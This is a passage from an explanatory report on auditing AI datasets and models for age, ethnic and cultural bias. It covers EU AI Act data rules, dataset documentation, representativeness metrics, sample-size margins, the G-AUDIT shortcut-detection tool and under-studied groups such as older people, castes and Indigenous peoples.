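| When Article 10 applies to uses such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
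| When Article 10 applies to products such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Commission had proposed requiring only that the processing be "necessary". In a January 2026 opinion, the EU's data protection authorities recommended keeping the stricter standard, according to the National Law Review. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) confirms that lawmakers restored it.

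Developers can already use Article 4a, because the amendment that added it took effect on 27 July 2026 and it belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that already applied. The aim was to let providers of high-risk systems start looking for bias before Article 10 requires it. Other organisations may use the exception, but it doesn't oblige them to check for bias. High-risk systems already on the market when Article 10 takes effect will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

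Anyone who uses the exception must meet several conditions:

- show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job
- limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes
- restrict access to authorised people and document it
- keep the data from other parties
- delete it once the bias has been corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
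- record why the processing was strictly necessary

These conditions reduce the risk that a list of people's ethnicities will be leaked or used for another purpose, but they also make repeated audits harder. A company that corrects a bias and deletes the ethnic data can't use the same records to check whether the bias returns after the next update. The ban on access by other parties also seems to rule out giving the data to an independent auditor, who would have to rely on the company's own totals or on separately collected data.

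According to the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the AI Act bans systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, but not the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric datasets. An auditor can therefore use software to label faces by race without breaching this ban if the photographs were lawfully acquired, but the GDPR must also allow the processing. Scraped photographs may not meet those conditions. The ban doesn't mention age.

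A separate Digital Omnibus would change the GDPR, but it isn't law yet. The Council of the EU, which represents member states' governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the Council wants to let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without asking for consent. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council would also keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. For now, anyone who processes ethnic data on the basis of a legitimate interest also needs an exception under Article 9.

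### Datasheets and machine-readable documentation

Auditors would have less to reconstruct if dataset makers recorded these details at the start. In 2018, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components. Its questions cover why the dataset exists, what it contains, how its makers collected and processed it, and how people may use and share it. One question is whether the dataset identifies subpopulations, for example by age or gender. The same year, Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets, which include the age, ethnicity and native language of both speakers and annotators.

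A completed datasheet can still leave out information an auditor needs. In MONET's datasheet, the answer on subpopulations says that a model inferred the labels and that age "skews toward adults", but it gives no percentages. Charts elsewhere in the paper show the distributions. The datasheet is more useful on consent and ethics review, since Aubin and colleagues state that they didn't obtain consent from the people pictured and that no ethics board reviewed the project.

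Machine-readable documentation puts information about a dataset in fixed fields that software can search. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released a widely used format called Croissant in 2024. Sites such as Hugging Face can generate much of a Croissant file automatically from the data, including file names and column types. An extension has fields for annotators' demographics and known biases, but someone has to fill them in.

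Many dataset makers don't document who is in their data. In a 2024 study of 7,433 dataset descriptions on Hugging Face, Xinyu Yang and colleagues found that 86% of descriptions for the 100 most downloaded datasets had every recommended section, compared with 7.9% for datasets with no downloads. The section on considerations for use, which covers bias and social impact, had the least text. The study counted whole sections, so it doesn't show how often the descriptions included age or ethnicity. Narrower reviews suggest that such details are often missing. For example, *Web(er) of Hate* found no annotator demographics for more than half of the hate speech datasets it reviewed.

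An age field also needs to show how the makers obtained the ages. "Participants of all ages" is almost useless to an auditor. An entry such as "Self-reported age in years, missing for 4%; 212 of 5,000 people were aged 75 or over" would let another team judge whether the dataset has enough older people for its purpose.

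## Measuring representation against a reference population

Suppose a datasheet shows that 212 of a dataset's 5,000 people, or 4.2%, are aged 75 or over. An auditor needs a reference population to judge whether that is enough, and the answer can differ greatly depending on the population chosen.

### Choosing the reference population

The simplest comparison divides a group's share of the dataset by its share of the reference population. A ratio of 1 means the two shares match. The table shows this calculation for the 4.2% figure, using invented population figures for a medical tool.

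| Reference population | Share aged 75+ | Ratio | Verdict on people aged 75+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residents of the country | 8% | 0.53 | Under-represented |
| Patients with the disease | 30% | 0.14 | Severely under-represented |
| Intended users, at workplace clinics | 2% | 2.1 | Over-represented |

In the review of public medical imaging datasets described earlier, 0.9% of patients were children. Dividing this by children's share of US residents (22%) gives a ratio of 0.04, and dividing it by their share of imaging examinations (about 4%) gives about 0.23.

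Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, recommend starting with everyone a model could affect. For a hiring system, that might be the active workforce rather than all residents. Once the system is in use, the developer compares this expected population with the people actually affected.

A system's current users can be a misleading reference population. If a speech app keeps misunderstanding older people, many of them will stop using it. A developer who then compares the training data with current users may find a close match even though the data contains few older voices. Patient records have a similar weakness as a reference because they leave out people who never received a diagnosis.

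For medical data, the right reference population also depends on the disease, because some diseases are more common in one sex. *Participation of Women and Older Participants in Randomized Clinical Trials* reviewed trials of cholesterol-lowering drugs and compared women's share of participants with their share of patients rather than their share of the general population. The ratio was 0.27 in trials on heart failure, 0.74 in those on diabetes and 1.27 in those on high cholesterol.

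A mismatch with the reference population isn't always a fault. *A generative approach for semantic auditing of electronic health records* describes a tool that flagged All of Us, an American health research programme, because it had larger shares of women and people from under-represented groups than the general population. The programme had set out to recruit groups that medical research often misses. The paper notes that such differences don't make a dataset unsuitable for research.

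A match on age or ethnicity also does not guarantee a match on anything else. UK Biobank, a large British collection of health data, excludes children, and its participants tend to be healthier, richer and better educated than the population, as Kassanje and colleagues point out. Even if it had the right proportion of 70-year-olds, their scans could be a poor guide to what is normal for 70-year-olds in deprived areas.

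### The participation-to-prevalence ratio

When the reference population is everyone with a disease, medical researchers divide a group's share of study participants by its share of that population and call the result the participation-to-prevalence ratio. *Underrepresentation of Women in Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Trials* uses the common convention that a ratio below 0.8 means under-representation and one above 1.2 means over-representation.

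*Representation of Older Adults and Women in Randomized Trials of Noninvasive Imaging* (Lim, Eris and colleagues, 2025) calculated it for the 53 trials of chest-pain scans mentioned earlier.

| Group | Median ratio | Middle half of trials |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | 2.13 | 1.73–2.43 |
| 65–74 | 0.74 | 0.56–0.83 |
| 75 and over | 0.21 | 0.11–0.33 |
| Women | 1.20 | 1.06–1.32 |

If people aged 75 and over made up 30% of patients, a ratio of 0.21 would mean they made up about 6% of participants. The age results come from only 21 of the 53 trials, because the others gave no usable breakdown. The ratio for women combines all ages, so it doesn't show whether women over 75 took part.

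The ratio works poorly for very large and very small groups. A group that makes up 90% of the population can't have a ratio above 1.11 (100 ÷ 90), so it can never count as over-represented under the usual convention. For a group that makes up 1% of the population, a proportional dataset of 200 people would include two members, and one fewer or one more would change the ratio from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5. Auditors should therefore publish the number of people beside the ratio.

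### Total variation distance and the Global Representativeness Index

A ratio describes one group at a time. The total variation distance summarises the mismatch across all groups:

distance = ½ × Σ |*p_i* − *q_i*|

Here *p_i* is group *i*'s share of the dataset and *q_i* is its share of the reference population. The table gives an example with four age groups.

| Age | Dataset | Population | Difference (points) | Ratio |
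|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–17 | 5% | 25% | −20 | 0.20 |
| 18–44 | 70% | 38% | +32 | 1.84 |
| 45–64 | 20% | 22% | −2 | 0.91 |
| 65+ | 5% | 15% | −10 | 0.33 |

The distance is ½ × (0.20 + 0.32 + 0.02 + 0.10) = 0.32. To match the population, the developer would have to replace 32% of the people in the dataset with people from other age groups.

Hadfield and Konya (2026), in *The Global Representativeness Index*, subtract this distance from 1, so higher scores are better. They designed the index for international surveys but also recommend it for auditing machine-learning datasets. The example scores 0.68, which is within the range they call "good" (0.6 to 0.8), even though people aged 65 and over have only a third of their share in the reference population.

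Merging the age groups into two, split at 45, makes the dataset look even better. People under 45 make up 75% of the dataset and 63% of the population, so the distance falls to 0.12 and the index rises to 0.88, which counts as "excellent". The index rises because the shortage of children now offsets part of the surplus of young adults. Merging groups can never lower the index, so a developer who wants a high score has a reason to use broad categories.

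A dataset can score "excellent" even if a whole group is missing. If the dataset had nobody aged 65 or over but included the other three groups in the right proportions, the distance would be 0.15 and the index 0.85. Leaving out a group in this way lowers the index only by the group's share of the population, so an ethnic group that makes up 3% of residents could be absent from a dataset that scores 0.97.

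Hadfield and Konya's scores varied widely depending on the categories used. They scored seven rounds of Global Dialogues, an online survey about AI with roughly 1,000 participants per round. The average score was 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent, 0.60 for country, and 0.34 for combinations of country, gender and age.

Some of that drop was unavoidable, because 1,000 people can't fill 2,699 combinations. In simulations, the best possible sample of 1,000 people scored 0.79. The survey scored about 43% of that maximum, which is a fairer measure of its sampling than the raw score. An index is hard to interpret unless the auditor also reports the number of groups and the size of the dataset.

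The index also depends on the reference population. Hadfield and Konya found that large surveys covering few countries scored below 0.22 on the most detailed comparison with the world's population. Their tests included Afrobarometer, which interviewed 53,000 people in Africa. Africa has about 19% of the world's people, so a survey conducted only there can't score above about 0.19, however well it represents Africans. The reference figures can also be out of date, as with the index's figures on religion, which are from 2010.

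Ecologists have long used an equivalent measure, the Renkonen similarity index, to compare the species at different sites. It takes the smaller of the two shares for each group and adds them up, which in the age example gives 5% + 38% + 20% + 5% = 68%. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) adapted the index to compare datasets with each other as well as with a population. A developer could use it to choose which datasets to combine, or to check whether a system's users still resemble the people in its training data.

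### What reweighting can and can't repair

If a dataset has the wrong mix of people, an auditor can still estimate an average for the whole population by giving some people more weight. In the age example, each person aged 65 or over would count three times (15 ÷ 5) and each child five times. The estimate then depends heavily on a few people, which makes it less precise. Survey researchers measure this loss with the design effect:

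design effect = Σ *q_i*² ÷ *p_i*

This comes to 2.15 in the example, so 1,000 people provide about as much precision as 465 people sampled in the right proportions.

Hadfield and Konya recommend publishing the design effect with the index, because the index penalizes a surplus and a shortage of a group equally. If 10% of a population is over 75, a dataset in which they make up 2% and one in which they make up 18% both score 0.92. The design effect is 1.33 for the first and 1.04 for the second, so a shortage of older people reduces precision much more than an equal surplus does.

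Reweighting can't help if a group is absent from the dataset, or if the members included are unusual for that group. For example, counting each healthy, wealthy 80-year-old three times doesn't show how a system would perform for a frail one.

### Combinations of attributes

Bahiru and colleagues use two scores to audit face datasets. One of them, Inclusivity, is the share of expected groups that are present for each attribute, averaged across age, race and gender. Because it checks each attribute separately, a dataset with enough older people, women and Black people but no older Black women can still get a perfect score of 1.

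Their Diversity score does examine combinations, dividing the number of people in the smallest combination by the number in the largest. A single empty combination therefore reduces the score to zero, even if the rest of the dataset is perfectly balanced. Hadfield and Konya use the name "Diversity Score" for a different measure, the share of sufficiently large population groups with at least one person in the sample. A group can therefore count as covered even when the sample includes too few of its members to measure how well a system works for them.

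Some measures compare a dataset with equal groups instead of a real population. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues describe two of these. The effective number of groups is

exp(−Σ *p_i* ln *p_i*)

and the Shannon evenness index divides the logarithm of this number by the logarithm of the number of groups present. The next table applies several measures to the four age groups in the example, and to a dataset that copies the population exactly.

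| Measure | Example dataset | Exact copy of the population | Standard of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio for people aged 65+ | 0.33 | 1 | Reference population |
| Global Representativeness Index | 0.68 | 1 | Reference population |
| Inclusivity | 1 | 1 | List of expected groups |
| Effective number of groups | 2.4 | 3.8 | Equal groups (maximum 4) |
| Shannon evenness | 0.63 | 0.96 | Equal groups |
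| Smallest group ÷ largest group | 0.07 | 0.39 | Equal groups |

The exact copy scores only 0.39 on the last measure because the population's groups differ in size. Equal groups may still be better for a training set, depending on how the model learns from each group. Hadfield and Konya also offer a compromise that makes each group's target proportional to the square root of its population share. In the age example, this would raise the target for people aged 65 and over from 15% to about 20%.

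Another weakness of Shannon evenness is that it counts only the groups present in a dataset. A dataset split equally between people aged 18–44 and 45–64 would score a perfect 1, even though it includes no children or older people.

In 2019, Abolfazl Asudeh and colleagues proposed searching a dataset directly for combinations of attributes with too few examples. The auditor sets a minimum number, and an algorithm looks for every combination that falls below it. A combination can leave some attributes open, such as "women aged 65 or over, of any ethnicity". Four age groups, five ethnic groups and two genders give 40 full combinations, or 90 in total when any attribute can be left open (5 × 6 × 3).

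The algorithm reports only the broadest gaps. If the minimum is 30 people and the dataset has 12 women aged 65 or over, each ethnic group within those 12 must also fall short. The auditor gets one finding instead of six and knows whom to recruit. This method requires no reference population, but the results depend on the chosen minimum, and a rare group can meet that minimum in a huge dataset even if its share is far too small.

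### How many people a group needs

A minimum of 30 may be enough to show that a group is present, but an error rate based on 30 people is very uncertain. For an error rate *e* measured on *n* people, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(*e* × (1 − *e*) ÷ *n*)

The table gives the margin for a measured error rate of 20%.

| People tested | Margin (points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
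| 50 | ±11.1 | 9%–31% |
| 200 | ±5.5 | 14%–26% |
| 500 | ±3.5 | 16%–24% |

If the dataset in the age example had 1,000 people, 50 of them would be 65 or over. Suppose a model makes errors on 20% of these 50 people and on 12% of the other 950. The gap is eight percentage points, but its margin of error is about 11, so the auditor can't rule out that the model works equally well for both groups. With 500 older people, the margin of error would fall to about four points, and the same gap would be clear evidence of a difference.

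Halving the margin of error takes four times as many people. Several recordings or photographs of the same person are less informative than the same number from different people, because errors tend to repeat for the same person. For example, 20 recordings from each of 50 older speakers are less informative than one recording from each of 1,000 older speakers.

The margin-of-error formula fails when a model makes no errors. If a model gets all 20 members of a group right, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a model with a true error rate of 14% would also get all 20 right about one time in 20. Finding no errors in a small group is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe for that group.

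Testing many groups can produce false positives. An auditor who compares 40 groups using 95% margins should expect about two to look different by chance, even if the model is equally accurate for everyone. The auditor needs to retest an unexpected gap on new people before treating it as real.

Merging small groups narrows the margins of error but can hide the differences that the audit is meant to find. *SHORTKIT-ML*, which tests ways of detecting bias in medical images, put Black, Asian, Hispanic and other patients into one "non-White" group because the samples were small. According to the paper, this may have hidden patterns specific to one group. When a group is too small to assess separately, it is usually better to say so than to report a merged result as if it applied to everyone in the merged group.

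### Whether an attribute gives away the label

A dataset can have the right number of people in every group and still lead a model to rely on a misleading correlation. In the earlier voice dataset example, a disease affected 300 of the 500 people over 60 and 100 of the 500 younger people, so a model could predict who was ill from age alone. To find such problems, an auditor has to check how attributes such as age relate to the labels, as well as the size of each group.

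Cramér's V ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect association. In the voice dataset, it is 0.41 for age and illness. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use it, among other measures, on datasets for recognising facial expressions, where women are often overrepresented among the happy faces and underrepresented among the angry ones.

An association between an attribute and a label is more dangerous if the model can infer the attribute from its input. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that checks for both the association and the model's ability to infer the attribute. It gives each attribute two scores.

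Utility measures how much an attribute reveals about the label. G-AUDIT bases it on mutual information:

MI(*A*; *Y*) = H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *A*)

*A* is the attribute, *Y* is the label and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. In the voice dataset, knowing someone's age reduces the uncertainty about whether they are ill from 0.97 bits to 0.85 bits. Age therefore provides about 0.12 bits, or 13% of the information needed. G-AUDIT also adjusts the result for the agreement expected by chance.

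Detectability measures how well a model can predict an attribute, such as age, from the image, text or record. The auditor divides the dataset into parts, trains a model on all but one and uses it to predict the attribute for the remaining part. This is repeated until every example has a prediction. If a disease changes how an image looks, the auditor trains separate models for patients with and without it. Otherwise, a model might seem to detect age when it is detecting a disease that is more common in older people.

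Drenkow and colleagues tested G-AUDIT on a collection of 25,331 images of skin lesions, leaving out images with missing attributes. The label was whether the lesion was cancerous.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
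| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the image's original dimensions had the highest scores on both measures. The researchers had resized every image, so the model must have detected other traces, perhaps of the camera or the clinic. ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes skin images from two clinics, one of which treated mostly high-risk patients and often put a ruler in the picture. A model trained on both sets could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* describes a system that had linked doctors' marks on the skin with cancer and gave 40% more false positives when the marks were visible.

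The utility of zero for skin colour doesn't show that the dataset is fair to patients of all skin colours. A dataset with almost no dark-skinned patients would also have a utility close to zero, because an attribute that hardly varies carries little information about the label. Association scores therefore can't replace counts of how many patients belong to each group.

An attribute that correlates with ethnicity can also mask an ethnic bias. Drenkow and colleagues examined 5,201 passages from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of three tasks, the clinical specialty was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. But about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, and all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were female, so a model that relied on the specialty could still treat patients differently by race or sex.

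High scores on both measures don't prove that an attribute is a harmful shortcut. Skin cancer is more common in older people, so a doctor might reasonably consider a patient's age. An expert has to decide whether a link between an attribute and a diagnosis reflects the disease or the way the hospital collected its data.

Some evidence suggests that the scores predict real damage. *Data AUDIT* (2023) tested an earlier version of the method for images and found that attributes with higher utility led to larger drops in accuracy. Among attributes with similar utility, the more detectable ones tended to cause larger drops. For the skin images, Drenkow and colleagues estimated the worst case by adding an artificial mark linked to cancer, training a model, and then reversing the link in the test images. When the link was as strong as those for year and image size, the model's AUC (its chance of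 ranking a cancer above a harmless lesion) fell by about 0.2. The drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use, because the test used a fully visible mark and reversed the link completely.

Small groups limit this kind of audit too. In a dataset of intensive care patients, Drenkow and colleagues merged or dropped categories with fewer than 100 people, including Guatemalan and Honduran patients. In *SHORTKIT-ML*, several other detection methods flagged bias every time in data that contained none, so an auditor should first try a method on data with the attribute labels shuffled.

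### An audit procedure

An auditor can combine these checks in the following order.

1. Describe what the system is for and whom it could affect. Choose a reference population before looking at the results, and note the source and year of its figures. If two populations are reasonable choices, use both.
2. Decide which groups and combinations to examine. Keep categories narrow enough to show known differences, for example by separating people aged 65–74, 75–84 and 85 or over.
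3. Establish each person's attributes, and record how reliable the method is and how many people remain unclassified.
4. List every group's count, share and ratio. Add the total variation distance or the index as a summary, stating how many groups it covers.
5. Search for combinations that fall below a chosen minimum. Set that minimum according to the margin of error the audit can tolerate.
6. Measure how strongly each attribute is associated with the label, and whether a model can detect it. Include recording conditions such as the hospital, camera or microphone.
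7. Ask people who know the subject, and members of the affected groups, to examine suspicious associations and a sample of the examples and labels.
8. Test the system separately on each group, and publish the margins of error. Say which groups were too small to judge.
9. Choose a remedy that fits the fault, such as recruiting more people, correcting labels or replacing a faulty instrument. Then repeat the audit on new data, and again once the system has real users.

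## Which kinds of bias are most often overlooked

An audit can reveal a gap only for the groups that auditors chose to check. A bias can escape notice because datasets don't record the relevant attribute, because benchmarks don't test for it, or because few researchers study it. These problems don't always occur together. For example, the tables of personal records used in much fairness research don't include religion, yet nearly a fifth of the papers in one review of AI bias research examine religion.

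The table ranks age, ethnicity and culture on all three.

| | Most covered | In between | Least covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded in datasets | Age | Ethnicity | Culture |
| Tested in benchmarks | Culture | Ethnicity | Age |
| Studied in papers on bias | Ethnicity | Age | Culture |

The order is rough because no count covers all three attributes in the same way. Ethnicity never comes last, but this is mostly because researchers pay so much attention to American racial categories. Coverage of an attribute as a whole is also a poor guide to coverage of particular groups, such as people over 85.

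### What datasets leave out

In the eye-care datasets and text-labelling papers described earlier, age appears more often than ethnicity or national origin. Culture appears least often because hardly any dataset has a field for it.

*Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research* (Simson, Fabris and Kern, 2024) examines 36 datasets of personal records in table form, such as loan applications and court files, and 280 uses of them in 142 papers from 2014 to mid-2021. It begins with eight sources of anti-discrimination law: six international human rights documents, American lending law and European hiring law. All eight name race and religion, but only four name age.

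None of the 36 datasets included religion, belief or political opinion. Three included disability or health, but no paper used this information to check for unfair treatment. Wealth and social class were more common, yet researchers seldom checked for bias against poor people, partly because income is often what their models predict. Simson and colleagues looked at fairness papers from two major conferences in 2023 and also found none that examined religion.

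Researchers therefore can't use these datasets to check whether a lending model rejects more Muslims than Christians with similar finances. Language models are easier to test for religious bias, because a researcher can write a sentence about an imaginary Muslim neighbour without knowing any real person's religion. Companies may hold records that published research doesn't use.

*A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (Le Quy, Roy and colleagues, 2021) lists the protected attributes, those on which researchers check for discrimination, in 15 popular datasets. Sex is listed for 12 datasets, race for seven and age for five. More than five of the datasets record age, however. For instance, a set of Taiwanese credit card records includes customers' ages, but the survey lists only sex, marriage and education as its protected attributes.

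The figure for sex may be slightly too high because it includes German Credit. Simson and colleagues point out that nobody can recover applicants' sex from that dataset's public file. Ten of the 22 papers that used the dataset reported recovering it.

### What benchmarks leave out

Culture has the most benchmarks, with 277 in the audit by Al Ghussin and colleagues, but many of them test knowledge of a culture rather than bias against its members. In *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026), Kumar, Gupta and colleagues at the company Enkrypt AI counted published stereotype benchmarks for nine kinds of bias and gave seven language models about 45,000 prompts. The stereotype score is the share of a model's answers that were stereotyped.

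| Kind of bias | Benchmarks | Average stereotype score |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 8 | 0.654 |
| Race | 7 | 0.606 |
| Religion | 4 | 0.581 |
| Politics | 2 | 0.838 |
| Social class | 2 | 0.758 |
| Health | 2 | 0.724 |
| Caste | 1 | 0.727 |
| Accent | 1 | 0.711 |
| Country | 1 | 0.650 |

Scores averaged 0.61 for the three kinds of bias with at least four benchmarks and 0.73 for the other six. Kumar and colleagues suggest that developers put more effort into correcting the stereotypes that benchmarks test for.

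The evidence for this is weak. Bias about countries, which has one benchmark, scored about the same as gender bias, which has eight, and the margins of error for caste and race overlap. The scores also may not be comparable. The paper treats 0.5 as neutral, but some questions offered four castes, so a model choosing at random would name any particular caste only a quarter of the time.

Age isn't among the nine kinds of bias, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that it needs more work. Tests for age stereotypes exist, including part of BBQ, the question-answering test described earlier, but researchers can leave that part out. For instance, *How Does Differential Privacy Affect Social Bias in LLMs?* (2026), which drew on several standard benchmarks, used BBQ's questions on gender, nationality, race and religion, but not those on age. It used only the gender and race descriptions from HolisticBias,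 which has more than 600 descriptions of people across 13 attributes.

### What researchers study

Two reviews counted how many papers examine each attribute. *Software Fairness* (Soremekun, Papadakis and colleagues, 2022) covers software engineering research. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) covers 189 papers from about ten years of leading AI and language conferences. A paper can count towards several attributes.

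| Attribute | Software engineering papers | AI and language papers |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | 24 | 151 (80%) |
| Race | 21 | 57 (30%, including ethnicity) |
| Age | 15 | 39 (21%) |
| Religion | 2 | 36 (19%) |
| Country or nationality | 6 | 25 (13%) |

Gender is also the most common topic in a keyword count of 4,140 papers on bias and stereotypes in language research. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) reports that 54.1% of the papers concerned gender and 25.8% race.

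Neither review has a row for culture, so nationality is the nearest substitute. Using it probably understates the amount of research on culture, since the *CultureMINE* survey found more than 375 papers on the subject. Many of those papers may not describe what they study as bias, so they wouldn't appear in a search for that word.

### Whether researchers neglect age

In *AI ageism* (2022), the sociologist Justyna Stypinska argued that AI research had "largely neglected" age compared with gender and race. The problem she describes includes biased datasets and algorithms, developers' own prejudices, the absence of old age from debates about AI, unequal effects on different age groups, and products that exclude older users. Two years later, Chu reported that a search with 14,611 results had yielded only eight studies that tried to correct bias against older people.

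Yet age comes third in both reviews of research papers, ahead of religion and nationality. Soremekun and colleagues attribute its high rank to a few old datasets. In software engineering, 19 papers used Adult, a set of American census records from 1994, 17 used German Credit and 11 used Bank Marketing, a record of a Portuguese bank's sales calls. All three have an age column, and a researcher can easily change the age in a table to see whether the model's decision changes. Changing someone's age in a photograph or voice recording is much harder, and many face, text and medical imaging datasets don't record age.

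Research that uses a dataset with an age column may not test for bias against older people. Researchers often divide customers in the German Credit dataset at age 25, and two of the five datasets for which Le Quy and colleagues list age contain Portuguese school students aged 15 to 22. A paper that compared customers under 25 with everyone else would count as age research in the software review, but it wouldn't qualify as one of Chu's eight studies, which had to address bias against older people.

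Stypinska's complaint is therefore justified for old age, but less so for age as an attribute. Soremekun and colleagues illustrate the confusion when they rank age third but give it as an example of a "rare" bias in their list of open problems.

Bias related to old age gets little attention, but it can be larger than racial bias. *FairLens* (2026) tested eight models that process images and text, using another model to label biased answers. In hiring tasks, 21.5% of answers about older people were labelled biased, compared with 15.8% for young people, a gap of 5.7 percentage points. The largest gap between racial groups was 3.0 points. Age gaps were also larger than racial gaps in legal and health care tasks.

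The comparison depends on the judging model, which may have biases of its own. It also uses broad groups, with three age bands and five racial categories, including "Other". The order of the racial groups varied between models, so averaging across models may have hidden some larger racial gaps.

### Children, the oldest people and broad age bands

Children receive little attention in research on bias, and they are also scarce in medical imaging datasets. Ghosh and Wilson name only a few papers on less-studied groups, one of which is about how AI systems portray teenagers. Tests of age stereotypes usually compare young adults with old ones, so they can't detect an assumption that all teenagers are reckless or addicted to their phones.

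The oldest people can be almost absent from datasets that seem to cover every age. APPA-REAL, a face dataset in Chu's review, has 7,591 images of people aged 10 to 95, but only 13 show people aged 90 or over. Someone who read only the age range might assume the dataset could show how well a system works for people in their nineties.

Age bands can also hide bias when they group young and old people together. Of the nine papers Simson and colleagues found that used the Bank Marketing dataset, three put customers aged 25 to 59 in one group and nearly everyone else in the other. A model might wrongly pass over 10% of the middle group, 4% of customers under 25 and 16% of those over 60. With equal numbers of young and old customers, their combined rate would also be 10%, so a test comparing the two groups would find no age gap.

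Such choices can affect which model looks fairest. The nine papers prepared the data in seven different ways, varying the version of the file, the protected attribute and the age bands. Simson and colleagues ranked 13 models on each of the seven resulting datasets. The rankings by predictive performance were similar, with an average correlation of 0.75 between datasets, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The average correlation for the fairness rankings was 0.04. A team could therefore choose the fairest model on one dataset and find it among the least fair on another. The experiment doesn't show how much the age bands alone contributed to these changes in ranking.

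### Ethnic groups outside the main American categories

Le Quy and colleagues list race for seven datasets, all from the United States, and list neither race nor ethnicity for the seven from elsewhere. A method that works well on these datasets may therefore never have been tested on data about Roma people in Hungary or Kurds in Turkey. American categories can also hide minorities within the United States. For decades the government classified people of Middle Eastern and North African descent as White, so a comparison by race could not reveal discrimination against them.

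Researchers often discard smaller groups even when a dataset records them. COMPAS, a dataset of Florida defendants whom a computer program had scored for their risk of reoffending, has six racial categories. Of 59 papers that used COMPAS and explained how they handled race, 38 dropped some people, 20 merged categories and one kept the data as it was. In 53 papers, only two groups remained.

The version of the COMPAS dataset that Simson and colleagues examined has 7,214 defendants, of whom 18 are Native American, 32 Asian and 637 Hispanic. An error rate of 35% measured on 18 people has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points, so keeping Native Americans as a separate group would show little about how well the program works for them without a larger dataset. For 637 people, the margin is less than four points, so sample size is not a good reason to drop Hispanic defendants or merge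 them into another group.

Caste, a hereditary social rank in South Asia, affects hundreds of millions of people, but Ghosh and Wilson found only two papers on it among the 189 they reviewed. More tests have since appeared. In *FairI Tales*, Nawale, Khan and colleagues (2025) tested 14 language models with 20,000 scenario templates involving 85 Indian castes, religions, regions and tribes. They found strong bias against marginalised groups, even when the models had to explain their decisions.

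Direct questions may not reveal caste bias. Kumar and colleagues found that a model may refuse to choose between a Brahmin (a high-ranking caste) and a Chamar (a low-ranking one) to lead a temple committee, but the same model fills in "Brahmin" when given a sentence about someone "pure and sacred" with the caste left blank. On average, models refused to link castes with negative words 8.7% of the time, but with positive words only 1.0% of the time. A test that covers only insults would miss this favouritism, just as a test for hostile ageism misses condescending ageism.

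None of the counts above has a separate category for Indigenous peoples. Kumar and colleagues do include the Gond, one of India's largest Indigenous peoples, but list them as a caste. Bias against a tribe is then included in the caste score, so nobody can tell whether it is worse than bias against castes. The bias test in *Inspect India Evals* (2026) treats tribal community and caste as separate categories.

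When a test adds questions about a neglected group, people who know that group need to check them. *Lost in Translation* (2026) introduced 21 test items on caste, tribal affiliation and labour migration. When the paper appeared, only the Hindi versions had been checked by a native speaker, though the researchers planned further reviews before releasing the items.

### Values, norms and differences within a country

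Values receive less attention than social norms. In the audit by Al Ghussin and colleagues, norms and morals had the most benchmarks, but almost every world region had no benchmark on values.

Researchers often study values by giving models questions from existing social surveys. *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025) gives the example of asking how important it is to keep time free for fun. Such questions are easy to score, but they are a poor test of whether a model can explain how a guest should refuse food without offending the host.

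Differences within countries are easier to miss, because many tests treat a country as a single group. Kumar and colleagues test for bias about countries by comparing rich ones, such as Japan, with poor ones, such as India and Nigeria. Their test for bias about accents includes an "Indian" accent, although a Tamil speaker from Chennai and a Punjabi speaker from Amritsar sound different. A model could treat India as favourably as Japan and still portray people from Bihar, one of India's poorest states, as uneducated.

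National tests can cover more kinds of bias. *Inspect India Evals*, for example, includes region, linguistic group, and urban or rural identity among its 13 categories. Most countries have no comparable test, and even this one would need enough questions about each region to detect prejudice against people from that region.

### Combinations of attributes

Intersectional groups may be less studied than Ghosh and Wilson's review suggests. It counts 34 papers on the intersection of gender with race or ethnicity, and 59 on gender with other attributes. Adding the 58 papers that studied only gender gives exactly the review's total of 151 papers on gender, so it seems to count every paper that examined gender and something else as intersectional. Some of these papers may have tested for bias against women and against Black people separately, without testing for bias against Black women.

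Soremekun and colleagues counted more narrowly and found only three software engineering papers that analysed intersectional bias. Their review is older and covers a different field, so the level of interest today is probably between what the two reviews found. Neither review gives a figure for age combined with ethnicity. Ghosh and Wilson count only combinations that include gender, so their count would leave out a paper on older migrants of both sexes.

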